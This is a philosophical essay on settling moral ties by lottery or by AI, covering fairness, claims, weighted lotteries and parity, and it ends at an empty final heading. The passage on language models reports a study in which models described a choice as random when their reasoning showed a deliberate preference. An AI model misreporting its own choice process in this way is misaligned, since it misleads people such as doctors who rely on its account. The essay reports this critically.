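# Breaking moral ties by lottery or by AI: fairness, randomness and responsibility

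## Moral ties and the ways of settling them

A moral tie is a choice in which the moral reasons for two or more options are equally strong. Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and two patients, Hill and Shaw, who will both die without it. They have the same illness at the same stage and the same prospects with the drug, and nobody has promised it to either of them. The doctor has every reason to treat one of them but no reason to choose Hill over Shaw or Shaw over Hill. People have long settled such cases by lot, tossing a coin or drawing straws. A doctor can now also give both patients' files to an AI system and ask it to choose. Whether this is equivalent to tossing a coin depends on how the system makes its choice. Whether the doctor is still responsible for the result is a separate question.

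Hill and Shaw each have a claim to the drug. A patient's claim is a reason to treat him that the hospital owes to him, beyond the good effects of treating him. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) takes this notion from the philosopher John Broome. Need, desert and merit can all ground a claim, and two people who need the same kidney and are equal in every morally relevant way have equally strong claims to it. If Hill gets the drug, Shaw still has an unmet claim to it.

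Patients always differ in some ways. Shaw may be taller, and Hill comes first in the alphabet, but neither fact breaks the tie, because a tie requires only equally strong reasons for choosing each patient. Champagne (2015) makes the same point about preferences in *Don't Be an Ass*, arguing that a trace of extra matter in one of two options does not by itself make that option more attractive.

Three other situations are easy to mistake for a tie. The doctor may be ignorant of a real difference, because the drug would work better in Shaw but nobody has run the blood test that would show it. The options may be too different to compare, as when a town must choose between an old forest and a new school and no common scale measures both. Or they may be on a par, Ruth Chang's term for two options that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. *AI-assisted rational decision-making*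 (Villiger, 2026) lists all three, along with vagueness, among philosophers' explanations of hard choices. The practical difference is clearest with ignorance, where the doctor should run the blood test before anyone tosses a coin.

### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, gives the standard account of what people do when their reasons don't settle which option to take. Choosing is deciding because of a difference between the options, whereas picking is taking one when no reason favours it over the others. A shopper who wants a tin of Campbell's soup and faces a row of identical tins picks one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says the paper deeply influenced his own work and adds that government officials, too, sometimes do well to pick.

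People can also pick between options that are not tied. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) describes two further cases in which the 1977 paper defends picking as rational. In the first, someone faces two doors that look the same, with treasure behind one of them, and may open either at random even though one is far better. In the second, someone who needs a hotel could compare a dozen but picks one to save the trouble. So a doctor's picking between two patients does not show that they were tied, because she may have lacked information or time.

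An old story suggests that picking between equal options is impossible. A hungry ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay, finds no reason to go to one rather than the other, and starves. The ass is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, though Champagne traces the problem back to al-Ghazali, who described a man stuck between two equally tempting dates. Leibniz agreed that where things are "absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", since a choice needs some reason.

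In *Opting*, a later essay, Ullmann-Margalit quotes that line and largely accepts it for choosing, but her own example points to a solution. Someone offers you a bowl of identical candies, you may take only one, and you prefer taking one to taking none. The ass also has an excellent reason to eat from one of the bales, since it will otherwise die, and lacks only a reason to prefer left or right. Standing still is a third option and much the worst, so the ass can pick a bale. The hospital can likewise pick a patient, because leaving the drug in the cupboard is worse than giving it to either man.

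Unlike soup tins, Hill and Shaw have claims. Ullmann-Margalit warns against treating all picking as trivial, since it is defined by the balance of reasons, whatever the stakes. A doctor who just says "Hill" has got the drug to somebody, but she has not held a lottery. A lottery is a procedure that gives each candidate a known chance and whose result nobody involved can predict or control. Nobody knows what chance Shaw had of being named, and something made the doctor say "Hill". Champagne discusses the social theorist Jon Elster's suggestion that some salient but neutral feature of the situation explains which option a person picks. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing. The dispute has no practical importance for soup, but it does on a ward, where Hill might be salient because he speaks the doctor's language.

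Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, treats picking and randomizing as separate ways of deciding when reasons fail to single out an option, alongside deferring and judging, and holds that each may suit different circumstances. In practice, randomizing still involves picking. Someone has to decide before a coin toss that heads means Hill, and Elster observes in his Tanner Lectures that this assignment cannot always be made by another lottery, so at some stage a person must pick. That pick is harmless as long as it comes before the toss, when the person making it cannot tell which man it will help. Broome's case for holding a lottery is, in brief, that a chance of getting the drug is the next best thing to getting it.

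### What an AI may do with a tie

If the doctor gives the two files to an AI, the system may choose a patient at random, because of a difference that the doctor missed or had set aside, or on grounds that nobody can see. It may name the same patient in all three cases.

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe how engineers deal with ties in one common design, the ensemble, in which several neural networks do the same task and vote on the answer. If the vote on a photograph splits evenly between "dog" and "cat", the program can check which animal was more common in the training pictures, or it can average the networks' confidence in their answers. If the tie survives, the program can fall back on an arbitrary rule, such as following the network with the lowest index number, or it can give each competing network a random number and follow the highest. Swanepoel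 and Corks insist on distinguishing the arbitrary rule from the random number, because only the rule gives the same, predictable result every time the same tie comes up.

If the program on the ward gives Hill and Shaw a random number each and the drug to whoever has the higher one, it works like a coin toss. Each man has one chance in two, and neither the doctor nor the programmer can predict who will get the drug.

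Suppose instead that the program compares confidence scores, and puts Hill's chance of survival at 71.3 per cent and Shaw's at 71.1. If the gap is real and matters morally, there was no tie, and the doctor has learned something she ought to know. If it is noise, or too small to count, the program has awarded the drug for a reason the hospital would not defend. Breaking the tie by past frequency is more troubling. With patients in place of dogs and cats, it would favour whoever most resembles the people who got the drug before, and a hospital may have removed income or postcode from its criteria to end that pattern. In all these versions, Shaw never had the kind of chance a lottery requires, because the data already determined the result when the files were entered.

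When a language model breaks a moral tie, the most likely problem is that its choice rests on hidden grounds. A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a probability distribution. The software usually draws at random from that distribution, but the draw is not an even lottery, because nobody has set the two options to equal probabilities.

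AI models can choose unevenly even when told to choose at random. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 tasks with interchangeable options, told them to choose at random, and repeated each task 50 times. In the most extreme case, one option came up 97 per cent of the time, when an even spread would have been 25 per cent. The researchers measured evenness by dividing the entropy of the answers by the highest entropy possible, so 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means a perfectly even spread. A coin that landed heads 97 times in 100 would score about 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.068 on the picture tasks in English, and the best score on the English text tasks was 0.784, by Kimi K2.5.

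Even the order of the options can shift the odds. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports a test with eleven pairs of words, in which models gave the word under study 75.5 per cent of the time when it was listed first and 62.6 per cent when it was listed second. If that carries over to patients, Hill's odds are better because the doctor pasted in his file before Shaw's.

Zheng and colleagues tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and newer models have since appeared. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a current model with time to think would do better. The researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who could not decide between two activities asked for a random pick. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, tended to pick the activity they had rated higher.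 The bias remained even when the models had a tool that reads the computer's clock, which they could have used to make a random choice. The replies mostly described the pick as random, even in cases where the summary of the model's reasoning pointed to a deliberate choice of the higher-rated activity.

None of these experiments concerned patients, and the AI's bias toward Hill or Shaw might be large or close to nothing. The doctor cannot tell from one answer, so she cannot state the chance that each man had, and the answer therefore does not qualify as a lottery. Villiger writes that AI can "play the role of a coin toss" for people who cannot or do not want to make a choice themselves, but he explicitly leaves the biases of AI systems out of his argument. Once those biases are taken into account, his remark holds only for a system that runs an actual draw.

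### Handing the decision over

Delegation, which is handing a decision to another person or to a machine, is common and often sensible. An essay by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, reprinted in *Decisions about Decisions* (2023), analyses it in terms of who bears the burdens of deciding. Some strategies spare the person who adopts them and shift the burden of the final decision to somebody else. Abdication is handing over a decision that one had a duty to make oneself, or no longer answering for a decision one has handed over. A doctor who lets a program draw between Hill and Shaw has delegated. She abdicates if her post required her own judgement on the case, or if she afterwards answers every question by saying that the computer decided.

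In the surveys behind *Indecision Modeling* (2020), people could choose which of two patients should get a kidney or leave the choice to a coin flip. The study's statistical models suggested that people sometimes flip largely to escape a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid personal responsibility. This finding is tentative, and such motives do not make the flip wrong. In *Random Choices*, the philosopher Steven Cahn thinks it misleading to call a random choice between equally attractive options irresponsible, and he seems to be right when the options really are equal.

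The doctor can be responsible in several senses. If Shaw dies, she is to blame only if she did something wrong, and with one course of the drug, somebody was going to die whatever she did. She may still have to explain the death. If Shaw's sister asks why he went without the drug, "nothing separated them, so we drew lots" is an answer, whereas "the system picked Hill" hardly is. The doctor also had a duty beforehand to make sure that the tie was real and that the program worked as she thought it did. If she never checked the program, she failed in that duty even if it turns out to draw fairly. If she did everything properly, she deserves no blame but can still owe the sister an explanation.

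### Five questions to ask of any case

1. Did each candidate have an equal chance? A single result cannot show this. Zheng and colleagues saw the lean in their models only because they asked the same thing 50 times, while a hospital that asks once sees a name.

2. Did the procedure keep improper reasons out? A rule that the lower file number wins can do so, provided nobody gave out the numbers with the drug in mind. Wealth and prejudice then play no part, and yet the patient with the higher number has no chance whatever once the numbers are fixed. A procedure can therefore pass this test and fail the test of equal chances.

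3. Could anyone predict or steer the result, and can others check this? A perfectly fair random number generator is no protection if the doctor runs it alone in her office, because she can run it again until it gives Hill.

4. Who chose the procedure? Elster's examples include a divorcing couple who agree to flip a coin for custody, and hospital administrators who decide to allocate kidneys by lottery. The couple bind themselves. The administrators bind patients who may never have heard of the lottery, and a doctor who turns to a chatbot on her own initiative has bound two men without even her hospital's say-so.

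5. Who answers for the result? It may be the doctor, the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it. Where a machine caused the outcome and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, and Shaw's sister has nobody to ask.

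## One dose and two strangers with equal claims: the case for a lottery

The common view is that the doctor with one course of the drug should toss a coin between Hill and Shaw, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. One man lives and one dies whether she tosses a coin or simply names Hill, and the expected benefit is the same. If a life saved counts as 1, a procedure that gives Hill a chance p and Shaw a chance 1 − p is worth p + (1 − p), which is 1 for any p. As Bradley and Stefánsson recount, the economist Peter Diamond used an example of this kind in 1967 to question John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Most of us think it better that the patient who goes without the drug had a fair chance of getting it than that he had none, but the sum does not reflect this difference.

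Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, also found the utilitarian approach inadequate and looked to fairness for an explanation. Peter Stone later argued instead that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of the decision. Other philosophers doubt that the doctor has any duty to hold a lottery.

### Equal claims and equal chances

Broome holds that fairness concerns how well each person's claim is met compared with other people's. "Fairness" (1990) argues that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. A hospital that locked the drug away and let both men die would therefore treat them with perfect fairness, but saving one life is reason enough to accept some unfairness. If one man is to get the drug, a lottery is the fairest way to choose him, because it gives both men the same chance even though only one is saved. Choosing Hill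 outright would make both their chances and their outcomes unequal.

Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the case for a lottery then depends on how much good is at stake. Two children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing may prefer staying at home to seeing the other win the toss, and on Broome's theory that preference has some justification. Nobody would say the same of Hill and Shaw if each preferred leaving the dose unused to seeing the other get it.

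Broome also wrote that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers take this to mean that an even chance of the drug partly satisfies Shaw's claim to it. Piller thinks this is a misreading. He interprets Broome as saying that a lottery partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment but does nothing for Shaw's claim, which remains wholly unmet if Shaw loses. Piller admits that the 1990 passage invites the other reading, since Broome says there that the argument works only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim.

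The best-known objections apply to the reading that Piller rejects. Their premise is that a lost chance is worth nothing to the loser. Wasserman (1996) makes this objection in *Let them Eat Chances* and also asks whether an expectation, if it is a good, grows more valuable the longer a person holds it. If it does, the hospital could benefit Shaw by drawing on Monday and announcing the result on Friday. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone builds on Wasserman's work. If the chance makes up for missing the drug, the loser ought to get a greater chance than the winner, who also gets the drug. But nobody can give the drug to some people and a greater chance of getting it to the rest.

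In *From Choice to Chance*, Henning tries to explain why a chance looks like a benefit. Several hungry people are waiting for one can of food, and the organisers hand out can openers before allocating the can. Everyone should take an opener, because whoever gets the can will need one, but those who get only an opener gain nothing. Henning thinks chances are similar. Within a lottery Shaw should want a larger chance, but it does not follow that a lottery is better for him than some other way of deciding. Suppose also that Shaw loses the toss, and the hospital then declares it void and offers him a new draw at worse odds. He would hardly complain that the hospital was taking away his earlier even chance.

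These arguments succeed against the idea that a chance is a small portion of the drug. They are weaker against Piller's version of Broome, because equal treatment need not benefit the person who gets it. A defendant who loses after a fair hearing goes to prison for as long as one who loses after a sham hearing, but he has one fewer complaint. Broome still needs to explain why equal chances are the treatment that matters, rather than, say, an equally careful reading of the two files. His main argument is that he knows of no other theory that explains the value of lotteries so well, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that lotteries have this value.

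### Keeping bad reasons out

In "Why Lotteries Are Just" (2007) and in the later book, Stone starts with what might sway the doctor. Anything that tips her toward Hill despite the tie, such as a shared language or a dislike of Shaw's manner, is a bad reason or no reason. A coin toss excludes all such influences, which Stone calls its sanitizing effect. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, he examines the three main arguments in Elster's work, from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives, and concludes that they all appeal to this effect. A toss also excludes good reasons, so he recommends lotteries only where the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones, and in an exact tie there are no good reasons to exclude.

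Stone holds that a just allocation must treat like cases alike, put stronger claims before weaker ones, and waste nothing. Leaving the drug in the cupboard is unjust under the last condition, whereas Broome considers it fair but wrong. A reviewer of *The Luck of the Draw* sides with Broome, arguing that giving the good to nobody has one moral advantage, equality, though this should not prevail.

George Sher had already asked, in *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980), what kind of control or foresight would make a draw unfair. Equal probability is difficult to use as a test, because if physical causes settle how the coin lands, one man's chance was always 1 and the other's was always 0. Sher accepts this, so for him even odds can only be a matter of what people know. If heads means Hill gets the dose, a doctor who can make the coin land heads has chosen Hill herself. She gets the same result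 if she cannot control the coin but knows it will land heads and assigns heads to Hill. A physicist in the corridor who can predict the toss does no harm, provided he keeps quiet and has no part in the arrangements.

Like the rule that the lower file number wins, a draw by birthday can keep out bad reasons and still give people very unequal chances. In an example Henning adapts from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, a doctor rolls a 365-sided die to select a day of the year and treats whichever man has the next birthday. The doctor does not know either man's birthday, so prejudice cannot affect the result. But if Hill's birthday falls a week before Shaw's, Hill wins on 358 of the 365 possible rolls, and Shaw has only about one chance in fifty.

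Something like this may have happened in real draws. Wasserman opens his paper with Elster's report of the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970. Critics challenged both because the birth dates came out in clusters that properly mixed lots would almost never produce. Nobody seems to have suspected that anyone intended the flaw or knew whom it would hurt. Both lotteries were therefore fair if ignorance is what makes a lottery fair, but the men with the worse odds had a grievance if real chances matter. Henning raises the same problem with a coin that everyone reasonably believes to be fair, until scientists examine it after the toss and find it heavily weighted against the loser. Stone's theory gives no reason to toss again, though many people who favour lotteries will think that the loser has been cheated.

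Henning concludes that the doctor may simply pick. He would see nothing wrong even if psychologists found that she picks the patient in the brighter shirt 99 times out of 100. He suggests that sex and race are different because a doctor influenced by them probably holds objectionable attitudes. He also doubts that a coin does much about prejudice, since a sexist's prejudice will already have distorted his judgement of what a man and a woman each deserve, so he will not find them tied in the first place. This is a good reason to be wary of apparent ties but a weak argument against the coin, because a hospital that cannot remove prejudice from its judgements of who deserves what still gains by keeping it out of the choice between patients judged equal.

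### When one claim is slightly stronger

Suppose Shaw's claim is slightly weaker than Hill's. Stone's condition that stronger claims come first then gives Hill the drug outright. Broome finds this hard to believe. Shaw fairly had a 50 per cent chance when the two were equally needy, and a minute difference in need should not leave him with "no chance at all". Broome also argues that if lotteries were used only for exact ties, the smallest difference between two claims would outweigh everything a lottery contributes to fairness, and that fairness is too important for that.

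He proposes a weighted lottery, which gives stronger claims a larger chance without reducing weaker claims to zero. If Hill's claim has strength 5 and Shaw's has strength 4, each man's chance is the strength of his claim divided by the total of 9. Hill gets 5/9, or about 56 per cent, and Shaw gets 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The doctor can write Hill's name on five slips of paper and Shaw's on four, and draw one. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, describes the theory as depending only on the relative strength of the claims, so claims of 10 and 8 would give the same odds.

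If Shaw's claim rises from 4 to 4.9, his chance in the weighted lottery rises to 4.9/9.9, or 49.5 per cent, and at 5 it reaches half. Under the rule that the stronger claim wins, his chance is still zero at 4.99 and jumps to half at 5.

Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would still give him the medicine about once in a thousand draws. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to her without a draw. Piller agrees, and he argues that Broome can agree too, because a weighted lottery with fair odds may still have an unfair result.

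Piller compares a weighted lottery between claims of 51 and 49 with one between claims of 90 and 10. In the close case, the weaker claim wins 49 draws in 100, but it is almost as strong as the claim it beats. In the lopsided case, it wins only 10 draws in 100, but each time someone with a claim nine times as strong gets nothing. Giving the good to the stronger claimant without a lottery would deprive the weaker one of a 49 per cent chance in the close case and only a 10 per cent chance in the lopsided one. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only between claims of similar strength. Hill's and Shaw's claims, at 5 and 4, look close enough, though there is no formula for deciding this.

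A hospital would need some way to arrive at the 5 and the 4. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Piller replies that claims are sometimes easy to measure, as when one person has put nine hours into a shared task and another has put in one. If one person would lose an arm and another a finger, he would give the stronger claim a chance of anywhere from about 75 to 98 per cent. He suggests that one could pick a number from that range at random and use it in the lottery. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this is the same as a single lottery at the midpoint, 86.5 per cent, and Kirkpatrick and Eastwood could ask what justifies that precise weight. Some American hospitals nevertheless set weights for scarce drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic.

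### One against five

Suppose next that Hill needs the whole course, while each of five other patients could survive on a fifth of it. John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), would toss a coin. He argues that nobody suffers five deaths, since each of the six stands to lose only his own life, and that giving each an even chance shows them all equal concern. Henning doubts that Taurek considered the toss a duty, although many of his followers do.

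Jens Timmermann's "individualist lottery" (2004) puts all six names in a hat. If Hill's name comes out, he gets all of the drug. If any other name comes out, that patient gets a fifth of the drug, and the other four share the rest because it is no longer enough to save Hill. The five therefore have a 5/6 chance of surviving, and Hill has a 1/6 chance. On average 1.67 people die, compared with 3 under Taurek's coin toss and 1 if the doctor treats the five without a draw.

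Timmermann's lottery also gives the larger group a better chance when somebody joins it. If a sixth patient could share the dose, the group's chance would rise to 6/7, whereas a coin toss gives the group 1/2 whatever its size. This meets Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon's earlier demand that each additional person should make some difference to the decision.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) agrees with Taurek that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but argues that the doctor should treat the five directly because saving five does enough extra good to override fairness. In his general theory, equal claims call for equal chances, but other reasons can outweigh fairness.

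Ben Bradley's *Saving People and Flipping Coins* raises a different problem for Taurek's coin toss. Batman believes in giving everyone an equal chance of survival, and the largest he can. The Joker has three hostages, Alice, Bob and Carol. He will divide them at random into a pair and a single, and Batman can save only one group. Each hostage has a 2/3 chance of landing in the pair, so each has a 2/3 chance of surviving if Batman's policy is to save the pair, but only 1/2 if his policy is to toss a fair coin. Timmermann's lottery gives each a chance of (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3), or 5/9. Before the Joker sorts them, all three hostages would want Batman to save the pair without tossing the coin. Afterwards, the single hostage would want him to toss it. So which policy gives everyone an equal chance, and the largest one, depends on whether the chances are measured before or after the hostages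 are sorted.

### A name already in the envelope

Timing matters for Hill and Shaw too. Instead of tossing a coin, the doctor could open an envelope in which somebody sealed one of their names a week ago. If nobody knows which name it is, is this as fair as tossing the coin now?

It matters how the name in the envelope was chosen. Elster holds that one random event anywhere in the chain makes the outcome random, so the random step need not come late. If a clerk tossed a coin last week and wrote down the result, that toss was the lottery. But if he wrote down the man he liked better, he made the choice himself and the envelope conceals it.

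A coin toss can also correct for a biased envelope. Suppose the paper inside says only "patient A" or "patient B", and the doctor tosses a coin before opening it to decide which man is A. If the clerk had a probability q of writing A, Hill's chance of getting the dose is ½q + ½(1 − q), which equals ½ whatever q is, even if the clerk always writes A.

Wasserman suggests that the good could be allocated without a draw, according to whether a newly discovered cluster has an odd or an even number of stars. The number was fixed long before either candidate was born, but nobody knows it or can exploit it, and Wasserman thinks equal ignorance is enough to make the choice fair. Broome, by contrast, thinks a candidate has a complaint if winning was "never on the cards". That complaint would apply to a rule that gives the drug to the man with the larger pancreas, even if nobody has measured either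 one.

For Shaw himself, the envelope may be just as good. Henning asks whether a person in danger should pay anything to have a coin toss instead of a name the rescuer has already written on paper. If the person thinks the name is as likely to be his as not, his prospects are the same either way and he should pay nothing. If he thinks it is slightly more likely to be his, he should prefer the paper. But Henning does not conclude that the paper is a fair lottery. Shaw's even odds reflect only his ignorance, and if ignorance were enough to make a lottery fair, nobody could be mistaken in believing a lottery fair.

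A more recent argument for the live draw is that it lets the doctor truthfully tell the loser that he could easily have won. If Shaw loses a coin toss, a slightly different flick would have saved him. If the doctor instead used the numbers that the two men drew in a university admissions lottery twenty-five years ago, the choice would still rest on a random draw, and one whose numbers everyone has forgotten. But a lower number would have sent Shaw to a different city, with different friends and a different life, so hearing that he could have won would not be much comfort. By this standard, a list drawn at random last week is almost as good as a toss, and a list based on genes or dates of conception is much worse.

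Foresight is the greater practical danger. Henning describes a scheme for an institution that repeatedly faces a man and a woman with equal claims. The institution writes out two alternating series, one starting with a woman and one with a man, and tosses a coin once to choose between them. This gives every future patient an even chance and keeps the totals for men and women level, which separate tosses cannot guarantee. But after the first case, everyone on the ward knows whether a man or a woman is next, and a doctor can delay a patient's case until the order favours that patient. Sher's worry about foresight therefore applies even though the series began with a fair toss. To prevent this, the hospital would need a long, irregular list and would have to keep it sealed.

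### A program that nobody can foresee

Suppose finally that the ward's AI system has no random step. It scores the two files and selects the patient with the higher score. The scoring is so complex that nobody, including its makers, can predict which patient it will select, but the same two files always produce the same result. Hill and Shaw have equal claims, and the system selects Hill.

On Broome's theory, Shaw has a complaint because the files had already determined the result. He never had a chance of winning, even though the doctor didn't know the result in advance, so using the program was no fairer to him than simply naming Hill. Jain, Creel and Wilson rely on Broome's theory when they argue for randomizing decisions that use machine learning.

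Wasserman's test is easier to pass, because everyone was equally ignorant of the result. But Sher's question about foresight reveals a weakness. Someone who cannot work out what the program will choose can still find out by running it early. A doctor who runs the two files on Sunday knows Monday's answer, so she can propose using the program if she likes that answer and a coin toss if she doesn't. Nobody can learn the result of a fair coin toss in advance. The program would pass only if nobody had been able to run it on these files before the hospital committed to the result.

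Stone's theory is harder to apply. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone (2009) holds that fair treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good. The doctor's intentions were innocent, and the program does keep her own prejudices out of the choice between the two men. But some feature of the files raised Hill's score, and if it was his postcode, a bad reason still influenced the choice. If only intentions matter, the choice was fair so long as nobody knew this, which is hard to accept. The draft lottery raised the same problem, but a program can repeat the same bias in every hospital that uses it.

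Stone offers a stricter test in *Lotteries and Probability Theory*. He considers four conceptions of probability and argues that only the logical one makes sense of what lotteries contribute to decisions. Logical probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a conclusion, regardless of what anyone believes. If the evidence supports "Hill" and "Shaw" equally, the program could count as a fair lottery even though its answer is already fixed. But a doctor who knows of the experiments on language models' lopsided "random" picks cannot treat the odds as even just because she doesn't know which name this model picks more often.

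Henning would not require a lottery, so he would not object to the program's unequal odds in themselves. He would object if it responded to race or sex, and the program is too opaque for the doctor to rule that out. The coin that fixed the envelope does not help here, because it worked only when the paper had nothing but "A" or "B" written on it. The program reads the patients' files, and Shaw's file still contains his age, history and postcode even if he is called "patient A".

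## Options that are neither better nor equal: does a coin toss still fit?

Hill and Shaw need the same drug for the same reason, so their claims seem equal. It is harder to believe that two goods of very different kinds are equal. Marsh has cancer of the larynx. An operation would give him about eight years to live but take away his natural voice. Radiotherapy would preserve his voice and give him about six years. He understands both treatments but, after a week's thought, cannot say that either is better for him. May he toss a coin, as the doctor could for Hill and Shaw?

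### One more month

Marsh's surgeon then finds a way to add a month to the eight years. If the two treatments had been equally good, the month should settle the matter in favour of the operation. Marsh is glad of the month and still cannot choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), explains what follows from cases like this. Applied to Marsh, her argument has five steps:

1. The operation is neither better nor worse for Marsh than radiotherapy.
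2. The operation with the extra month is better than the operation without it.
3. The operation with the extra month is still not better than radiotherapy.
4. If the operation and radiotherapy were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved operation would then be better than radiotherapy, which contradicts step 3. So the two treatments are not equally good.
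5. The operation is therefore neither better than radiotherapy, nor worse, nor equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument, and Chang traces its first version to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Steps 1 and 3 are Marsh's own judgements, and another patient might find that a month is enough to decide between the treatments. Chang cites a study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that people do judge this way. If a month seems too short to notice, the surgeon can offer three. The argument works as long as the change is clearly an improvement and Marsh still cannot rank the treatments.

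The case of Hill and Shaw would not pass this test. If Hill's prospects with the drug had been slightly better, his claim to it would have been slightly stronger than Shaw's, regardless of what the doctor should then have done.

### Parity and commitment

Chang concludes that two options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls parity. She asks whether the difference between them has a direction and whether it has a size. When one treatment is better, the difference favours it and has some size. When the two are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is real but favours neither. Options tend to be on a par when they are very different in kind and roughly as good as each other overall. A large enough improvement to one option still makes it better, so Marsh would take an operation that gave him thirty years.

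Parity, unlike equality, is also not transitive. Radiotherapy is on a par with both the original operation and the improved one, but the two operations are not on a par with each other, because the improved one is better.

The facts about the treatments give Marsh no further reasons, but Chang thinks Marsh can now add one himself. He might commit himself to talking with his grandchildren in his own voice for as long as he lives. By putting his will behind that feature of radiotherapy, he would give himself a new reason to choose it, and he might then have most reason to choose it. Another patient could commit himself to seeing his grandchildren grow up, and might then have most reason to choose the operation. Unlike a promise, such a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and Marsh can withdraw it a moment later.

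Marsh does not have to commit. Chang also allows what she calls drifting, which could mean choosing radiotherapy because the clinic is nearer. She counts drifting as rational but says that tossing a coin between options on a par would be intrinsically irrational. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, because if Marsh may choose on the basis of a shorter bus ride, it is unclear why he may not choose by tossing a coin. Chang could say that a drifter still chooses the option intentionally, but so does someone who goes along with a coin toss.

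Chang's later essay *Human in the Loop!* (2024) explains that "intrinsically" here means that the relation between the two options cannot itself make it permissible to toss a coin between them. Outside considerations, such as saving time, might still make a coin toss acceptable in an emergency.

### Ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

A simpler explanation is that one treatment is better for Marsh and he doesn't know which. Chang replies with examples in which the chooser's own judgment settles the comparison. Someone offered severe pain for a week or a moderate headache for a year may find neither less painful, without finding them equally painful, and nobody else can correct him. This reply is less convincing for Marsh, who has never lived without his voice. Chang says that he needs only practical certainty, but she accepts that this is harder to reach when more is at stake. Marsh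 should therefore first talk to people who have had the operation. If he can learn nothing more, his ignorance is no reason to avoid tossing a coin. Chang compares such a choice to one between two black boxes.

Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s made the small-improvement test standard, took the test to show that the options cannot be compared at all. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, retell Chang's argument against this. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a talentless composer, so sculptors and composers can be compared, and the question whether he was more creative than Mozart is difficult but not senseless. Similarly, an operation that gave Marsh only one more day of life than radiotherapy would clearly be worse, so years of life and a voice can be compared. Raz's side can answer that comparison works at the extremes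 but fails in the middle. If so, reasoning cannot settle the choice between Marsh's treatments. Chang calls an arbitrary selection in that situation plumping, to distinguish it from picking between equals, and a coin is as good a way to plump as any.

Broome thinks the trouble comes from vagueness. Perhaps Marsh's voice is worth somewhere between one and three years of life to him, and nothing fixes the figure more exactly. If it is worth a year and a half, the operation is better, because it gives him two extra years. If it is worth two and a half, radiotherapy is better. The additional month only moves the dividing line from two years to two years and a month, so it doesn't settle which treatment is better. On this account, step 1 of the small-improvement argument is too strong, because we can't conclude that neither treatment is better just because it is unsettled which one is.

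In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome supports this with a puzzle about two choices in a row. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French, but the puzzle also fits Marsh. On Monday Marsh turns down the eight-year operation and chooses radiotherapy. On Tuesday, before treatment starts, the best surgeon leaves, so the operation offers only seven and a half years. Marsh changes his mind and has the operation. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he has ended up with a worse operation than the one he refused.

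Vagueness explains what went wrong. If Marsh's voice is worth less than two years to him, he should have had the operation on Monday. If it is worth more than a year and a half, he should have kept to radiotherapy on Tuesday. Whatever the figure, at least one of the choices was a mistake. If he had tossed a fair coin each day, he would have had a one in four chance of making this pair of choices. Anyone who settles such a matter by coin should therefore toss once and keep to the result.

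Chang's theory gives Marsh some protection too, since a commitment to his voice on Monday would still favour radiotherapy on Tuesday. Broome considers this only a partial solution. People can drift into the first choice, and even many commitments may leave two options unranked.

Chang and Broome also disagree about what vagueness would permit. Chang says that if it is indeterminate what Marsh should do, he may settle it any way he likes. She objects to the vagueness theory because this would make his choice too easy. Broome holds that in the middle zone neither option is definitely permissible, and that refusing the operation becomes less permissible as the operation improves. With eleven extra months, the operation would be better unless Marsh's voice were worth nearly three years. An even coin gives both options the same chance however good the operation is, so on Broome's view it seems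 to fit the middle of the zone better than the edges.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, accepts coin tosses more readily than Chang does. On this view, someone who cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona as holiday destinations may toss a coin, but a toss often seems unfitting for Sartre's student. This is more plausible than a general ban. A tourist loses little by letting a coin decide, whereas Marsh would miss a chance to work out what he wants from his remaining years.

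### Machines that would notice a hard choice

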